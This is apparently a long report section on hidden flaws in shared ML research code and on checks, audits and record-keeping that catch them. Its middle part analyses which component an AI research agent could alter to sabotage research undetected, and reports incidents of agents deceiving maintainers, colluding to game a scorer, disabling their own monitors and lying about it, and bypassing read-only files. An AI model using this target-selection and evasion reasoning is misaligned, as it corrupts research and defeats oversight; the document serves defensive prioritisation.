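If a paper reports a recall of 0.8, a precision of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, then 20% of the files must be faulty. If the dataset is known to have only 5% faulty files, at least one of the published numbers is wrong, but you can't tell which from the formula.

Using checks of this kind, Shepperd and colleagues found that 262 of 2,456 results were inconsistent. The inconsistent results came from 16 papers. Seven papers made a statistical mistake, running many significance tests without allowing for the extra false alarms that many tests produce. One paper had both kinds of error, so 22 of the 49, or 45%, contained at least one. (At one point the text gives 22 out of 35, but the paper's own counts show 19 errors among the 35 papers whose figures could be checked, and three among the other 14.)

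Some of these errors may be typing mistakes that changed no conclusion. The researchers also reused a sample from another project, so 45% isn't an estimate for machine learning in general. But the checks can't detect errors that leave the numbers consistent, such as leakage or a wrong scoring rule, so Shepperd and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher.

Destefanis and colleagues, including Shepperd, returned to the same field in a January 2026 audit. They counted 427 "issues" in 101 randomly chosen papers from 2019 to 2023, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. This doesn't show that errors had become more common, because the issues included unsuitable measures, missing links to code and publication behind a paywall. The two audits can be compared more directly on correction for multiple tests. In 2019, 7 of the 12 papers that needed this correction had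 failed to make it fully. In the later sample, 18 of the 46 papers that used significance tests had made no correction. That could be an improvement, but the first sample is too small to be sure.

Similar checks in other fields have found similar rates. Destefanis and colleagues cite an audit of 100 highly cited papers on medical images, about 30% of which reported inconsistent figures. Shepperd and colleagues cite a much larger study of psychology papers, half of which contained a statistical result that didn't match its own test. In 12% of the papers, the mismatch could have changed a conclusion, which suggests that most detectable errors are probably harmless.

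### How long flaws last in other fields

The length of time between a flaw's introduction and its public identification varies widely:

| Flaw | Introduced | Made public | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
| Debian's predictable keys | September 2006 | May 2008 | 20 months |
| File order in the chemistry scripts | 2014 | 2019 | About 5 years |
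| Constant in Microsoft's ROUGE package | Around 2015 | 2023 | About 8 years |
| Bug in brain-imaging software | Around 2000 | 2015–2016 | About 15 years |

Five cases are too few to establish a typical figure. But Debian's flaw lasted 20 months even though it was in security software, which many people are paid to check for weaknesses. Unlike scoring code, security software also has attackers with a strong motive to find flaws.

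The brain-imaging case also shows that a first estimate of the damage can be far too high. *Cluster failure* originally stated that its results called some 40,000 studies into question, which was roughly the whole fMRI literature. Many people took that figure for the number of contaminated results. The authors later corrected the sentence, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the riskiest combination of method and settings. Some of those papers' conclusions would survive a reanalysis.

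### Do many users find the errors?

Programmers have an old argument for trusting popular open code, which the writer Eric Raymond summed up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". People use a popular program on different computers, with different data and for different purposes, so some of them will run into its flaws. They can then read the code and publish what they find. All the flaws in the table eventually became public, most of them through outsiders. The Hawaii group exposed the chemistry error just by using a second operating system. A private script with the same mistake might have misled its owner for her whole career.

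A researcher choosing between a popular scoring package and one she has just written should normally choose the popular one, because a flaw is less likely to stay hidden when more people use the package. If each of $N$ users independently has a probability $p$ of noticing and reporting a flaw, the probability that it stays hidden is $(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 0.1%, a flaw has a 90% chance of staying hidden with 100 users, a 37% chance with 1,000, and less than a 1% chance with 5,000. Rivera-Landos and colleagues also found no convincing effect from 18 silent bugs in PyTorch in their experiment, which further supports using the popular package.

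The argument is weak because it assumes that $p$ stays the same as $N$ grows. If people check a component less because it is popular, $p$ falls. For a user who installs a package as one part of a larger program and never compares its output with anything, $p$ is practically zero. Researchers on hundreds of papers missed the ROUGE constant, though presumably all of them had the ability to spot it. Wide use is good evidence against errors that users would notice, such as crashes and absurd scores, but weak evidence against a score that is two points too high.

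The fact that people found these flaws also doesn't show that they find most flaws. A flaw enters the record only after someone discovers it, so the record favours flaws that are easy to find. Suppose programmers introduce 100 flaws on the same day. Half are easy and take a year to find on average, and half are hard and take 20 years. If discoveries happen at random at those rates, the position after five years is:

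| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 50 | 11 | 61 |
| Still hidden | 0 | 39 | 39 |

The true average time to find a flaw is 10.5 years across all 100, but the average for the 61 known flaws is a reassuring 1.2 years. If there had been only 61 flaws, all easy to find, the average would have been about one year and the record would look almost the same, even though no flaws would remain. Nobody could tell from the list of discoveries alone which situation they were in.

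A random audit doesn't depend on anyone having noticed something wrong, but it counts only the errors that the auditors' method can detect. The record of accidental bugs is an even poorer guide to planted flaws, because someone who plants a flaw can choose one that is hard to detect.

### Do AI reviewers change the economics?

If reading code becomes easy enough, $k$ may fall below $b$, and a single user would have reason to check a component for herself. An AI reviewer can also read a whole program as easily as its latest change. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is among the best evidence that reading code is starting to get easier. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that such faults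 are now much easier to find than they were a short time ago.

The agents and the researcher counted 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers counted 249. They differed most over overly lenient tests, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. Lenient tests raise scores, so they are the faults developers have the least incentive to look for. Both counts are probably too low, because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

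AI reviewers have also found old errors in heavily used code. In January 2026 the start-up AISLE reported that its AI system had found all twelve of the security flaws that OpenSSL fixed that month, some of them more than twenty years old. Millions of people had depended on that code, and experts had searched it for decades. Security flaws are well suited to AI review because the finder can often prove them, for instance by making the program crash. A wrong weighting in a metric can't be proved this way, and the reviewer has to know what the metric was supposed to calculate. Invented references are also easy to find, because a program can look them up. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, found the fake citations at NeurIPS after human reviewers had missed them.

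Reports that take little effort to produce can also add to the maintainers' work. In the same month, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced that the project would stop paying for reports of security flaws, because worthless reports, many of them AI-generated, were taking up too much time. An AI reviewer reduces the work of spotting possible errors far more than the work of confirming and fixing them, and volunteers still do most of the confirming and fixing.

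The amount of code that needs review is growing too. Code per engineer at Anthropic has risen 45-fold, so reviewing all of it would cost 4.5 times as much per engineer as before, even if AI made each line ten times cheaper to review. Most of that review would have to be automated, as the review of the company's agent transcripts already is. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

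AI review therefore reduces the effort of reading trusted components and weakens the habit of looking only at changes, but it does less about the other reasons these components are rarely reviewed again. A maintainer who receives a correct report of a flaw still has to decide whether to fix it and make new scores no longer comparable with years of published ones. The researchers who published those scores still have little reason to recheck them.

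## How could an AI research agent choose which component to alter?

The people who protect research code can't keep rechecking everything, so they need to estimate which component an agent would alter to mislead its users. Research sabotage here means deliberately altering research so that the people who rely on it reach a wrong conclusion. For instance, an agent might make a dangerous model look harmless in a safety test. There is no public case of an AI system doing this through a shared component, so the evidence comes from human attackers, simulations, and AI agents that interfered with shared software for other reasons.

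### Five criteria that conflict

The earlier estimate of the damage from a flaw counts every changed conclusion as equally bad. Someone planting a flaw would care which conclusions changed, so affecting many experiments is worth less to them than the estimate suggests. An agent that wanted to slow down a whole field would gain from every extra experiment its flaw affected. But an agent that wanted one decision to go wrong, such as whether to release a particular model, would only need to affect the experiments behind that decision. Its effect on other users would just make the flaw more likely to be noticed.

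The agent would also have to predict which way a flaw would push the results. In an invented example, a flaw in a widely used component affects 1,000 experiments and changes the conclusions of 100, 50 in the direction the agent wants and 50 in the other. Research becomes less reliable but doesn't lean towards any particular answer. A flaw in a narrowly used component affects 20 experiments and changes the conclusions of ten, nine of them in the direction the agent wants. This second flaw changes a tenth as many conclusions but is much better at misleading people about one question. Prediction is hard because a flaw's effect depends on the methods being compared, and researchers may use a shared component to test methods that didn't exist when the agent altered it.

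Time to discovery matters only up to the moment of the decision. If people find flaws at random at a steady rate, and the average flaw lasts $\tau$ months, the chance that one is still hidden after $t$ months is

$$e^{-t/\tau}$$

If flaws last 20 months on average, as long as Debian's predictable keys did, a flaw has an 86% chance of lasting three months and a 30% chance of lasting two years. Eventual discovery therefore gives little protection to a company that decides every few months whether to release a new model.

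Access means what the agent can change. Outsiders can propose changes to a public library, but its maintainers decide whether to accept them. Inside an AI company, editing research code is the agent's job. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that this work gives models opportunities to put subtle bugs into oversight tools or corrupt the training data of future models. An agent can also gain access by writing a component itself. If colleagues then adopt its scoring script, the script's reach grows without any further change to review.

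If someone finds the flaw and it looks like an honest mistake, the maintainers correct it and carry on. If it looks deliberate, they have reason to recheck everything the same agent wrote, and probably everything other copies of the same model wrote.

No component does well on all five criteria. The most widely used components tend to have maintainers who control what goes in, so the ones an agent can edit freely tend to have few users. A small error looks like a slip but may be too small to change the decision, and a larger one produces scores that people question. A series of errors that all favour the same side will also look suspicious, even if each one seems innocent.

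### Comparing five components

The ratings in this table are judgements based mostly on how accidental bugs have behaved. Nobody has measured them. The access column applies to an agent working inside an AI company.

| Component | Reach | Predictable effect on conclusions | Time to discovery | Access | Resemblance to an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric code | High within one benchmark | Fairly high | Long, unless a second scorer exists | Medium | High |
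| Data splits | High within one dataset | Medium | Long | Low for published splits, high for new ones | High |
| Tokenizers | High within one model family | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Baselines | Low, but higher if others copy the score | High | Medium | High | High |
| Defaults | High | Low to medium | Long | Medium | Very high |

The effect of changing metric code is easy to predict because the code computes the score directly. The wrong ROUGE constant probably lasted about eight years, but people noticed the confusion over MMLU quickly because Meta had published its own score.

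The effect of altering a baseline has an easily predicted direction. The agent usually trains the baseline itself, and poor tuning looks like haste. But most baselines are used in only one paper, which limits how far a flaw can spread. The faulty LUFFY baseline did reach a second paper when other researchers copied its scores.

Faulty splits can last a long time, as the duplicates in CIFAR did, but those duplicates raised all six models' scores and hardly changed their ranking. Altering a split is therefore a fairly poor way to favour one method over another, but a better way to make every model look more capable than it is.

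A default has no single right value, so a poor choice is hard to distinguish from an honest difference of opinion. But a default's effect depends on all the other settings. Porian and colleagues needed over 900 training runs to work out how a few ordinary choices had distorted one exponent, and it is hard to see how anyone could have planned that distortion. Tokenizers seem the least attractive target. Developers rarely choose one, its effects are spread across everything the model does, and anyone with a copy can inspect the vocabulary.

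For a company that wants to protect its own release decisions, the scoring code and baselines behind those decisions come first, followed by any splits the company made itself. For a whole field, published splits and library defaults would rank higher, because the number of experiments a flaw can spread to matters more.

### What human attackers chose

People have deliberately attacked upstream components, meaning software that other software depends on, and two cases are especially well documented. One involved XZ Utils, a free data-compression package included in most versions of Linux. From late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful improvements, while other accounts complained that its one overworked volunteer maintainer was too slow. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden back door. The apparent target was a separate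 remote-login program that loaded XZ's code indirectly on some Linux systems.

The attacker had therefore avoided the login program, which security experts watch closely, and chosen a neglected part that it depended on. This took more than two years. About five weeks after the release, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that his logins were taking half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. Most users had not yet received the altered version. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

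Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2006 with the support of the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen the method's constants could hold a secret key for predicting its output. The method stayed in the standard for years. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST then advised people to stop using the method. It was slow, so few programmers would have picked it on its merits, but the company RSA had made it the default in a widely used security library. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. RSA denied ever intending to weaken its products.

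Both cases show that capable attackers will put years of effort into an upstream component. Experts had a good technical reason to distrust Dual_EC_DRBG after about a year, but that wasn't enough to get it removed. The XZ back door was discovered because of a side effect its designer presumably hadn't considered.

The effects of research sabotage are harder to predict than those of a back door. A back door only has to let its owner in, and the attacker can test that in advance on a private machine. Someone who wants to change what researchers conclude has to predict the results of experiments that other people will design. A back door can also leave ordinary users' results unchanged, because it opens only for the person with the secret key, whereas a flaw in metric code has to change scores that other people will see.

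### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 an AI agent attempted something like the XZ attack, but much less competently. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into simulated company networks. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, gave the agents open internet access, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and most came from a single agent.

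That agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. According to The Hacker News, it expected an automatic update to carry the altered program onto a machine inside the simulated network. The project was unrelated to the test. The agent found it by searching the internet for terms related to the exercise, and a name happened to match. SC Media reports that the maintainer rejected the code after an outsider warned that it was malicious.

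The agent chose the program partly for its reach, but it was wrong about that reach. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the attack would still have harmed the people who develop and install the program.

The agent sought control of a machine to finish its assigned task, and AISI explains its behaviour the same way, so this wasn't research sabotage. No experiment's conclusion depended on the code. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although AISI notes that agents sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI can't say for certain whether the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

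The attack on Hugging Face in the same month is more relevant here because the agents involved were interested in an evaluation harness. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining its records of the incident. OpenAI had been testing agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many of them began looking for a general way to get a passing score. They wrongly believed that the scorer also checked how each agent had reached its answer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

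Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to prioritize learning about the scorer over stealing answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This is roughly what one would expect if hundreds of agents had to pass the same scorer, since one trick would work for all of them.

The agents were trying to pass their own tests. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, when an agent reasoned about falsifying the record of its actions, its target was always the automated scorer, never a person. That motive is why the case falls short of research sabotage, but a trick that worked would still have contaminated the results. OpenAI would have overestimated how well its models could attack software, much as if the scorer had contained a planted flaw.

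*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a later case that is harder to classify, involving two internal coding jobs at OpenAI in October. One agent, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off safety alerts while repairing a testing system. The other removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to avoid monitoring. Both changes weakened oversight of the agents themselves, and the report doesn't mention any altered research results.

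### How often do models sabotage work in simulations?

Incidents show that misbehaviour can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) at Google DeepMind ran Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from what Lindner and colleagues call overeagerness, in which a model plays a role too enthusiastically or pursues its goal too hard. Making the simulations more realistic and removing the nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate of sabotage close to zero.

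So 2–3% is a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary work, and it doesn't measure how often a model would pick a shared component. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models from another developer as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They reached a similar result, finding no confirmed research sabotage. Two of the models often refused to take part in the research tasks, but a refusal is visible, so it doesn't mislead anyone.

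These results are reassuring about the models tested, but ruling out rare behaviour takes a great many runs. If sabotage never occurs in $n$ independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After a thousand clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Anthropic's internal platform had 30,000 agents working at once in August, and at that scale even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean three saboteurs at any given time.

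A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to avoid this problem by starting from real coding sessions. They cut off 100 sessions partway through and had a second AI model continue each one, playing both the user and the computer. None of the three models they tested said outright that it was in a test, and only 5 of the 900 continuations contained any hint of suspicion.

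In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Depending on the model, it got round the restriction in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. The agents generally treated the restriction as an obstacle, and nothing suggests they wanted to mislead anyone. When Lim and Neo added a written project rule against changing such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. The files were simulated and the scenario steered the agents towards the restriction, so the percentages don't apply to everyday work. They do suggest that making a shared scoring script read-only does little to protect it from an agent that can remove the restriction.

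### Would shared components be the natural target?

One argument that an agent would choose a shared component is that it would have to avoid detection only once. Suppose reviewers catch 2% of harmful changes. If an agent tried to corrupt 100 experiments separately, the chance that all 100 changes would pass is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. A single change to the scorer that all the experiments share has a 98% chance of passing. It would then affect every experiment in the same way, so comparing their results wouldn't reveal it, and few people would read the altered line again. Agents at AI companies already have permission to edit such code, so they wouldn't need the two years that Jia Tan spent earning the trust of the XZ Utils maintainer.

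The behaviour of the ExploitGym agents adds some support. They had many different tasks, but hundreds of them worked on fooling the one scorer they all shared.

This argument assumes that the agent needs to corrupt a hundred experiments. If a decision depends on only three, three separate changes have a 94% chance of all passing, so altering a shared component offers almost no advantage.

The opposing argument is that shared components are a poor target, because more use gives people more chances to notice a flaw, and that scattered changes to one-off experiments are the greater worry. If each use carries a 0.2% chance that someone notices the flaw, the probability of discovery is 86% for a component used 1,000 times, but 0.6% for a script that somebody runs three times and never opens again.

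The agent would also have far more information about the one-off experiment. It can see the data, the methods being compared and the result its user expects, so it can predict what a change will do. With a shared component, it would have to guess how the change would affect thousands of experiments it has never seen, some of which might produce an absurd score and prompt an investigation. The agent in AISI's test couldn't work out whether its target used the software it was attacking. A human saboteur might still choose a shared component to avoid writing hundreds of separate flaws, but an AI agent can write the extra code with little effort.

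These two calculations give opposite answers because one counts the chance of detection when the agent makes the change, and the other counts it each time someone uses the component. The choice of component then depends on how often users notice flaws, and the long life of the ROUGE constant suggests that they seldom notice one with no visible effects.

The two sides are largely describing different settings. A popular public library has many users and maintainers who can refuse a change, so it is probably a poor target for an agent that wants a particular conclusion. An internal scorer at an AI company may have only a few dozen human users but supply every number in a safety assessment. Such a scorer deserves protection first, because it strongly affects one decision, is easy to access, and has few people around it who might notice a change. Where a decision depends on two or three experiments,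 the one-off code behind them needs the same care.

### Is honest error the larger problem?

All known failures in shared research components so far have been accidental, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that unintended errors alone could lead people to trust an unsafe system. On this view, a company that puts its effort into guessing an agent's motives is preparing for something that may never happen while real errors accumulate.

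There is also direct evidence that research agents produce unreliable work without planning to mislead. Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Nihar Shah and his colleagues tested two agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the agents made up results when experiments didn't go as expected, and ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome. Shah said the problems took "a lot of sleuthing to track down".

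The team's paper, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), also tested whether AI auditors could spot such faults. Auditors who had only the finished paper did about as well as chance, but they did significantly better when they also had the code and the logs of the agent's actions. This supports the practical half of the argument, that the same defences work against both dangers. Someone reading the code can see that an agent leaked test data into training without knowing whether it did so on purpose. The file permissions in Lim and Neo's study are another such defence, since a company that wants to stop agents from changing its scoring code needs a real barrier whether the agents are hostile or overeager.

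This is probably the most useful of the three positions for a company with no such defences, because the company can start work without settling what its agents want. But the same defence can protect much less well against sabotage than against accidental mistakes. Suppose automatic tests cover 90% of the places where a mistake could occur. They will catch about 90% of accidental mistakes if those are spread evenly, but an agent that can read the tests and wants to plant a flaw can work in the remaining 10%, and the tests may catch nothing. A reviewer that is a copy of the same model might share the agent's motive as well as its blind spots. Defences designed for accidental mistakes therefore protect against sabotage only to the extent that the agent can't predict, edit or carry out the checks itself.

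## Which checks find such flaws, and which results must then be redone?

Anyone who reads the line that sets β to 1.2 in Microsoft's ROUGE package sees a plausible number and a comment vouching for it. Running code is often a better test than reading it, provided the reviewer has something to compare the output with:

| Compare the output with | Flaws this finds | Flaws this misses |
|---|---|---|
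| A reference implementation | Mistakes in copying or translating the original | Mistakes in the original, and inputs nobody tried |
| Answers known in advance | Crashes and wrong results on the chosen inputs | Errors that make no difference on those inputs |
| A property that must hold | Some wrong results, even if nobody knows the right one | Errors that leave the property intact |
| A second, independent implementation | One programmer's slips | Misunderstandings that both programmers share |
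| Other numbers in the same paper | Scores that the described experiment couldn't produce | Scores that are wrong but possible |

### Reference programs and known answers

Grusky found scoring errors in 16 of 17 ROUGE packages by running them against the original program. Such a comparison can miss errors if it covers too few inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 69 programs from one specification, a set of rules for deciding when to launch a missile interceptor. Of the 69 programs, 48 matched a reference program on 200 random inputs, but these 48 failed an average of 387 times each on a further million inputs. A program that fails that often has a 93% chance of passing a 200-input test.

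Small samples work better for scoring code, because a flaw has to change many grades before it matters. A flaw that shifts a model's accuracy by two points must change the grades of at least 2% of its answers, and a random sample of 200 answers will include at least one of the changed grades 98% of the time. The sample needs answers from every kind of model in the comparison, because a sample of short answers would not reveal a rule that rejects only long-winded ones.

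A reviewer with no reference program can work out a few answers by hand, but she has to choose the inputs carefully. If she tests the Microsoft package by scoring a text against itself, precision and recall are both 1, so the score is 1 whatever β is, and the package passes. The earlier sentence about the storm and the two schools is a better test because it scores 0.727 with the right β and 0.739 with the wrong one.

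Testing with extreme inputs is a good way to expose crashes. *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (Herbold and Haar, 2020) tested 72 algorithms from three established libraries on deliberately difficult data, such as numbers close to the largest a computer can store. The tests found eleven previously unknown bugs, two of which could use up so much memory that other programs on the machine crashed too. The tests checked only whether the software ran, so a program that returned a wrong score without an error would have passed.

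Some of those bugs appeared only with particular hyperparameter values. Testing every combination of ten settings with three values each would take 59,049 runs. Changing one setting at a time would take 21 runs but would miss a flaw like the DeepSpeed bug, which appeared only when offloading and gradient accumulation were used together.

### Properties that must hold

Nobody knows in advance what the loss of a training run should be, but some runs should give the same loss as each other. Training with gradient accumulation should give the same loss as full-batch training, and Hugging Face learned of the error in its Trainer because the two losses differed. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, in which they change the input in a way whose effect on the output they can predict and check that the output changes as expected.

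The same idea would have exposed the ROUGE constant, even to someone who didn't know what β should be. Swapping a text and its reference swaps precision and recall, which leaves an F1 score unchanged. But with β at 1.2, the storm sentence scores 0.739 one way and 0.716 the other. A programmer might have weighted recall more heavily on purpose, but the mismatch would at least have been a reason to check.

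Checking any single property is not enough to find every flaw. The ROUGE wrapper that treated each letter as a word gives the same score when the two texts are swapped and a perfect score when a text is compared with itself, but it would have failed a test against one example worked out by hand.

### Can one AI model write both versions?

If there is no trusted reference program, a second programmer can write the component again from its definition and compare the two versions' outputs. With AI agents, this takes little work. But if two copies of the same model write the two versions, both may make the same mistake in interpreting the definition, and their matching outputs would then look like evidence that the component is correct.

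Engineers have tested the general idea for decades under the name N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the majority output is used. It works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

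Ron and colleagues repeated that experiment with agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the million inputs, 429 caused at least two of the 48 programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. The remaining groups therefore averaged about 416 failures, which is no better than a single program. Without the reference program, nobody could have told whether their group was one of the 68%.

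Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the effect of using the same model. They collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models and calculated how much of the benefit expected from independent failures majority voting actually delivered:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{\text{reliability of the vote}-\text{average reliability of one program}}{\text{reliability if failures were independent}-\text{average reliability of one program}}$$

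Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, compared with roughly 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five achieved 0.44 of the possible gain overall, but groups from a single model achieved less than 0.3. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so asking one model for Python and Rust versions adds little independence.

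Ambiguous specifications can't fully explain the shared failures, because Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems with precise specifications. Some of the overlap in failures occurs because some tests are harder for everyone, and their calculation only partly corrects for this. Knight and Leveson's volunteers also shared failures, so neither study shows that AI programmers are worse than people in this respect.

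Both studies count programs that fail on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differ. A reviewer comparing two programs would notice differing outputs, so the number of shared failures overstates how often a comparison would miss a flaw. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models also agree more often on the same wrong answer, so better models may not solve the problem.

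A company that wants a second scorer should therefore have a different model or a person build it from the written definition, without seeing the first version. This matters even more if the company suspects sabotage, because copies of the same model may also share a motive.

### Scores that can't be right

Arithmetic checks need neither the code nor the data. The free program *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) takes a paper's scores, their number of decimal places and a description of the experiment, and checks whether any possible set of results could have produced those scores.

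In one example, a test set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples, and a model gets 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives right. Its accuracy is 931/1,100, or 0.8464. If the paper reported 0.8474 instead, the model would need between 932.03 and 932.25 right answers, allowing for rounding, and no whole number lies in that range. Real cases usually involve several scores that are possible separately but not together. For scores averaged over several test sets, the program uses integer programming, a way of searching for whole-number solutions without trying them all.

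Kovács and Fazekas had earlier applied these tests to more than 100 papers on tracing blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They found an evaluation flaw that biased the ranking of algorithms in almost all the papers. A retinal photograph is a disc on a black background, and papers differed in whether they counted the background, where any program can tell that there are no vessels. In an invented example, the background makes up 30% of the image and a method gets 94% of the disc right. Counting the background raises its accuracy to 95.8%, so it appears to beat a better method that scores 95% on the disc alone. The two ways of counting imply different numbers of vessel-free pixels, so one can work out from a paper's published scores which one it used.

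The tests can occasionally detect leakage too. In an earlier study, researchers had to rebuild the methods from 11 papers on predicting premature birth to show that all 11 misused oversampling, a technique that creates artificial examples of the rarer outcome. Kovács and Fazekas report that the published scores alone are enough to detect this misuse, presumably because the artificial examples change the number of cases in the test data.

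The evidence they call "indisputable" shows only that the scores don't fit the experiment as described. A typo or a wrong description of the dataset would produce the same mismatch. They also warn that DConfusion, the older technique associated with Shepperd's group, ignores rounding and averaging and can flag sound results as inconsistent. If that applies to the group's audit of 49 papers, some of the 262 results it marked inconsistent may have been sound.

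Most of the flaws that matter here would pass these consistency checks. A harness that wrongly rejects the answer "(b)" still produces a consistent accuracy, and so would an agent that altered the grades before calculating the scores. The check on accuracy alone also becomes weaker as test sets grow, since with 10,000 examples every accuracy from 0 to 1 with four decimal places is possible.

### Dividing 100 review hours

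Most teams review what has just changed. The invented example below compares that with allocating review time according to expected damage, which is the chance of a serious flaw multiplied by the number of conclusions it would contaminate. The earlier damage formula estimates that number.

| Component | Lines changed this month | Chance of a flaw | Conclusions at stake | Expected damage | Hours by changes | Hours by damage |
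|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | 0 | 5% | 400 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Data split | 0 | 5% | 200 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Training library | 200 | 10% | 60 | 6 | 20 | 15 |
| New experiment script | 800 | 40% | 10 | 4 | 80 | 10 |

Review has diminishing returns, so the example assumes that $h$ hours of review find an existing flaw with probability $1-e^{-h/20}$, which is 63% after 20 hours and 92% after 50. Reviewing by changes then saves about 8 conclusions on average, and reviewing by damage saves about 30. The extra hours on the new script are largely wasted, because the first 20 or so would probably have found the flaw.

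The advantage depends on the 5% figure for old code, which is a guess. The figure might be lower if earlier users had already found most of the flaws in the scoring code and the split, but it would have to fall to about 0.6% before reviewing by changes did equally well.

A team can't justify 50 hours on unchanged scoring code every month, but it can review the code on a schedule. If it does so every $R$ months and each review has an independent chance $q$ of finding a given flaw, the average time to discovery is

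$$R\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a yearly review finds half of the existing flaws each time, a flaw lasts 18 months on average. Reviewing every six months cuts that to nine. These averages assume that each review has an independent chance of finding a flaw, but someone who accepted a line of code last year will probably accept it again. The team should therefore change the reviewer or the method each time. It should also choose some of the review dates at random if agents can see the schedule.

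Researchers should recheck a shared component whenever its underlying libraries change or they put it to a new use, as well as on a schedule. For example, a scoring rule written for one-word answers should be rechecked when researchers first use it on a model that writes long ones, even if nobody has changed the code.

### Records that make a recall possible

When a check finds a flaw, somebody has to trace the results it affected. This is a recall in the carmaker's sense, unrelated to the score of the same name. A carmaker can recall one batch of faulty brakes because it knows which cars have them. Researchers need similar records:

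| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Version of every component, including indirect ones | Did the experiment run the flawed code? |
| Settings | Did they trigger the flaw? |
| Hash of the data | Which copy of the dataset did it use? |
| Seed | Could chance explain a changed score? |
| Raw outputs | Can someone recalculate the score without running the model? |

A dataset's name is not always enough to identify it, but a hash, a short code computed from a file, changes if anything in the file changes. Post points out that the 2014 English–German test set for machine translation exists in two versions. The organisers found problems during the competition and removed about a tenth of the sentences, leaving 2,737. They later released a corrected set of 3,004. Many researchers didn't know there were two versions and never said which one they had used.

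Post's sacreBLEU handles part of this record-keeping automatically. Alongside the score, it prints a signature that a researcher can paste into a paper. After the metric's name come short codes joined by plus signs, for example:

| Code | What it records |
|---|---|
| `c.mixed` | The scorer kept capital letters distinct from small ones |
| `l.en-de` | The system translated English into German |
| `#.1` | The scorer compared each sentence with one human translation |
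| `s.exp` | The smoothing method |
| `t.wmt14` | The test set |
| `tok.13a` | The rule for splitting text into words |
| `v.1.2.10` | The program's version |

The longer test set would appear as `wmt14/full`. Since version 2.0.0, sacreBLEU has put the score and signature in a standard format that other programs can read. If someone found a bug in version 1.2.10, a text search for "v.1.2.10" would find the papers that printed that string.

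The signature covers only the scoring. It doesn't include the training procedure, the seed or the translations, so the papers would be easy to find but possibly hard to correct.

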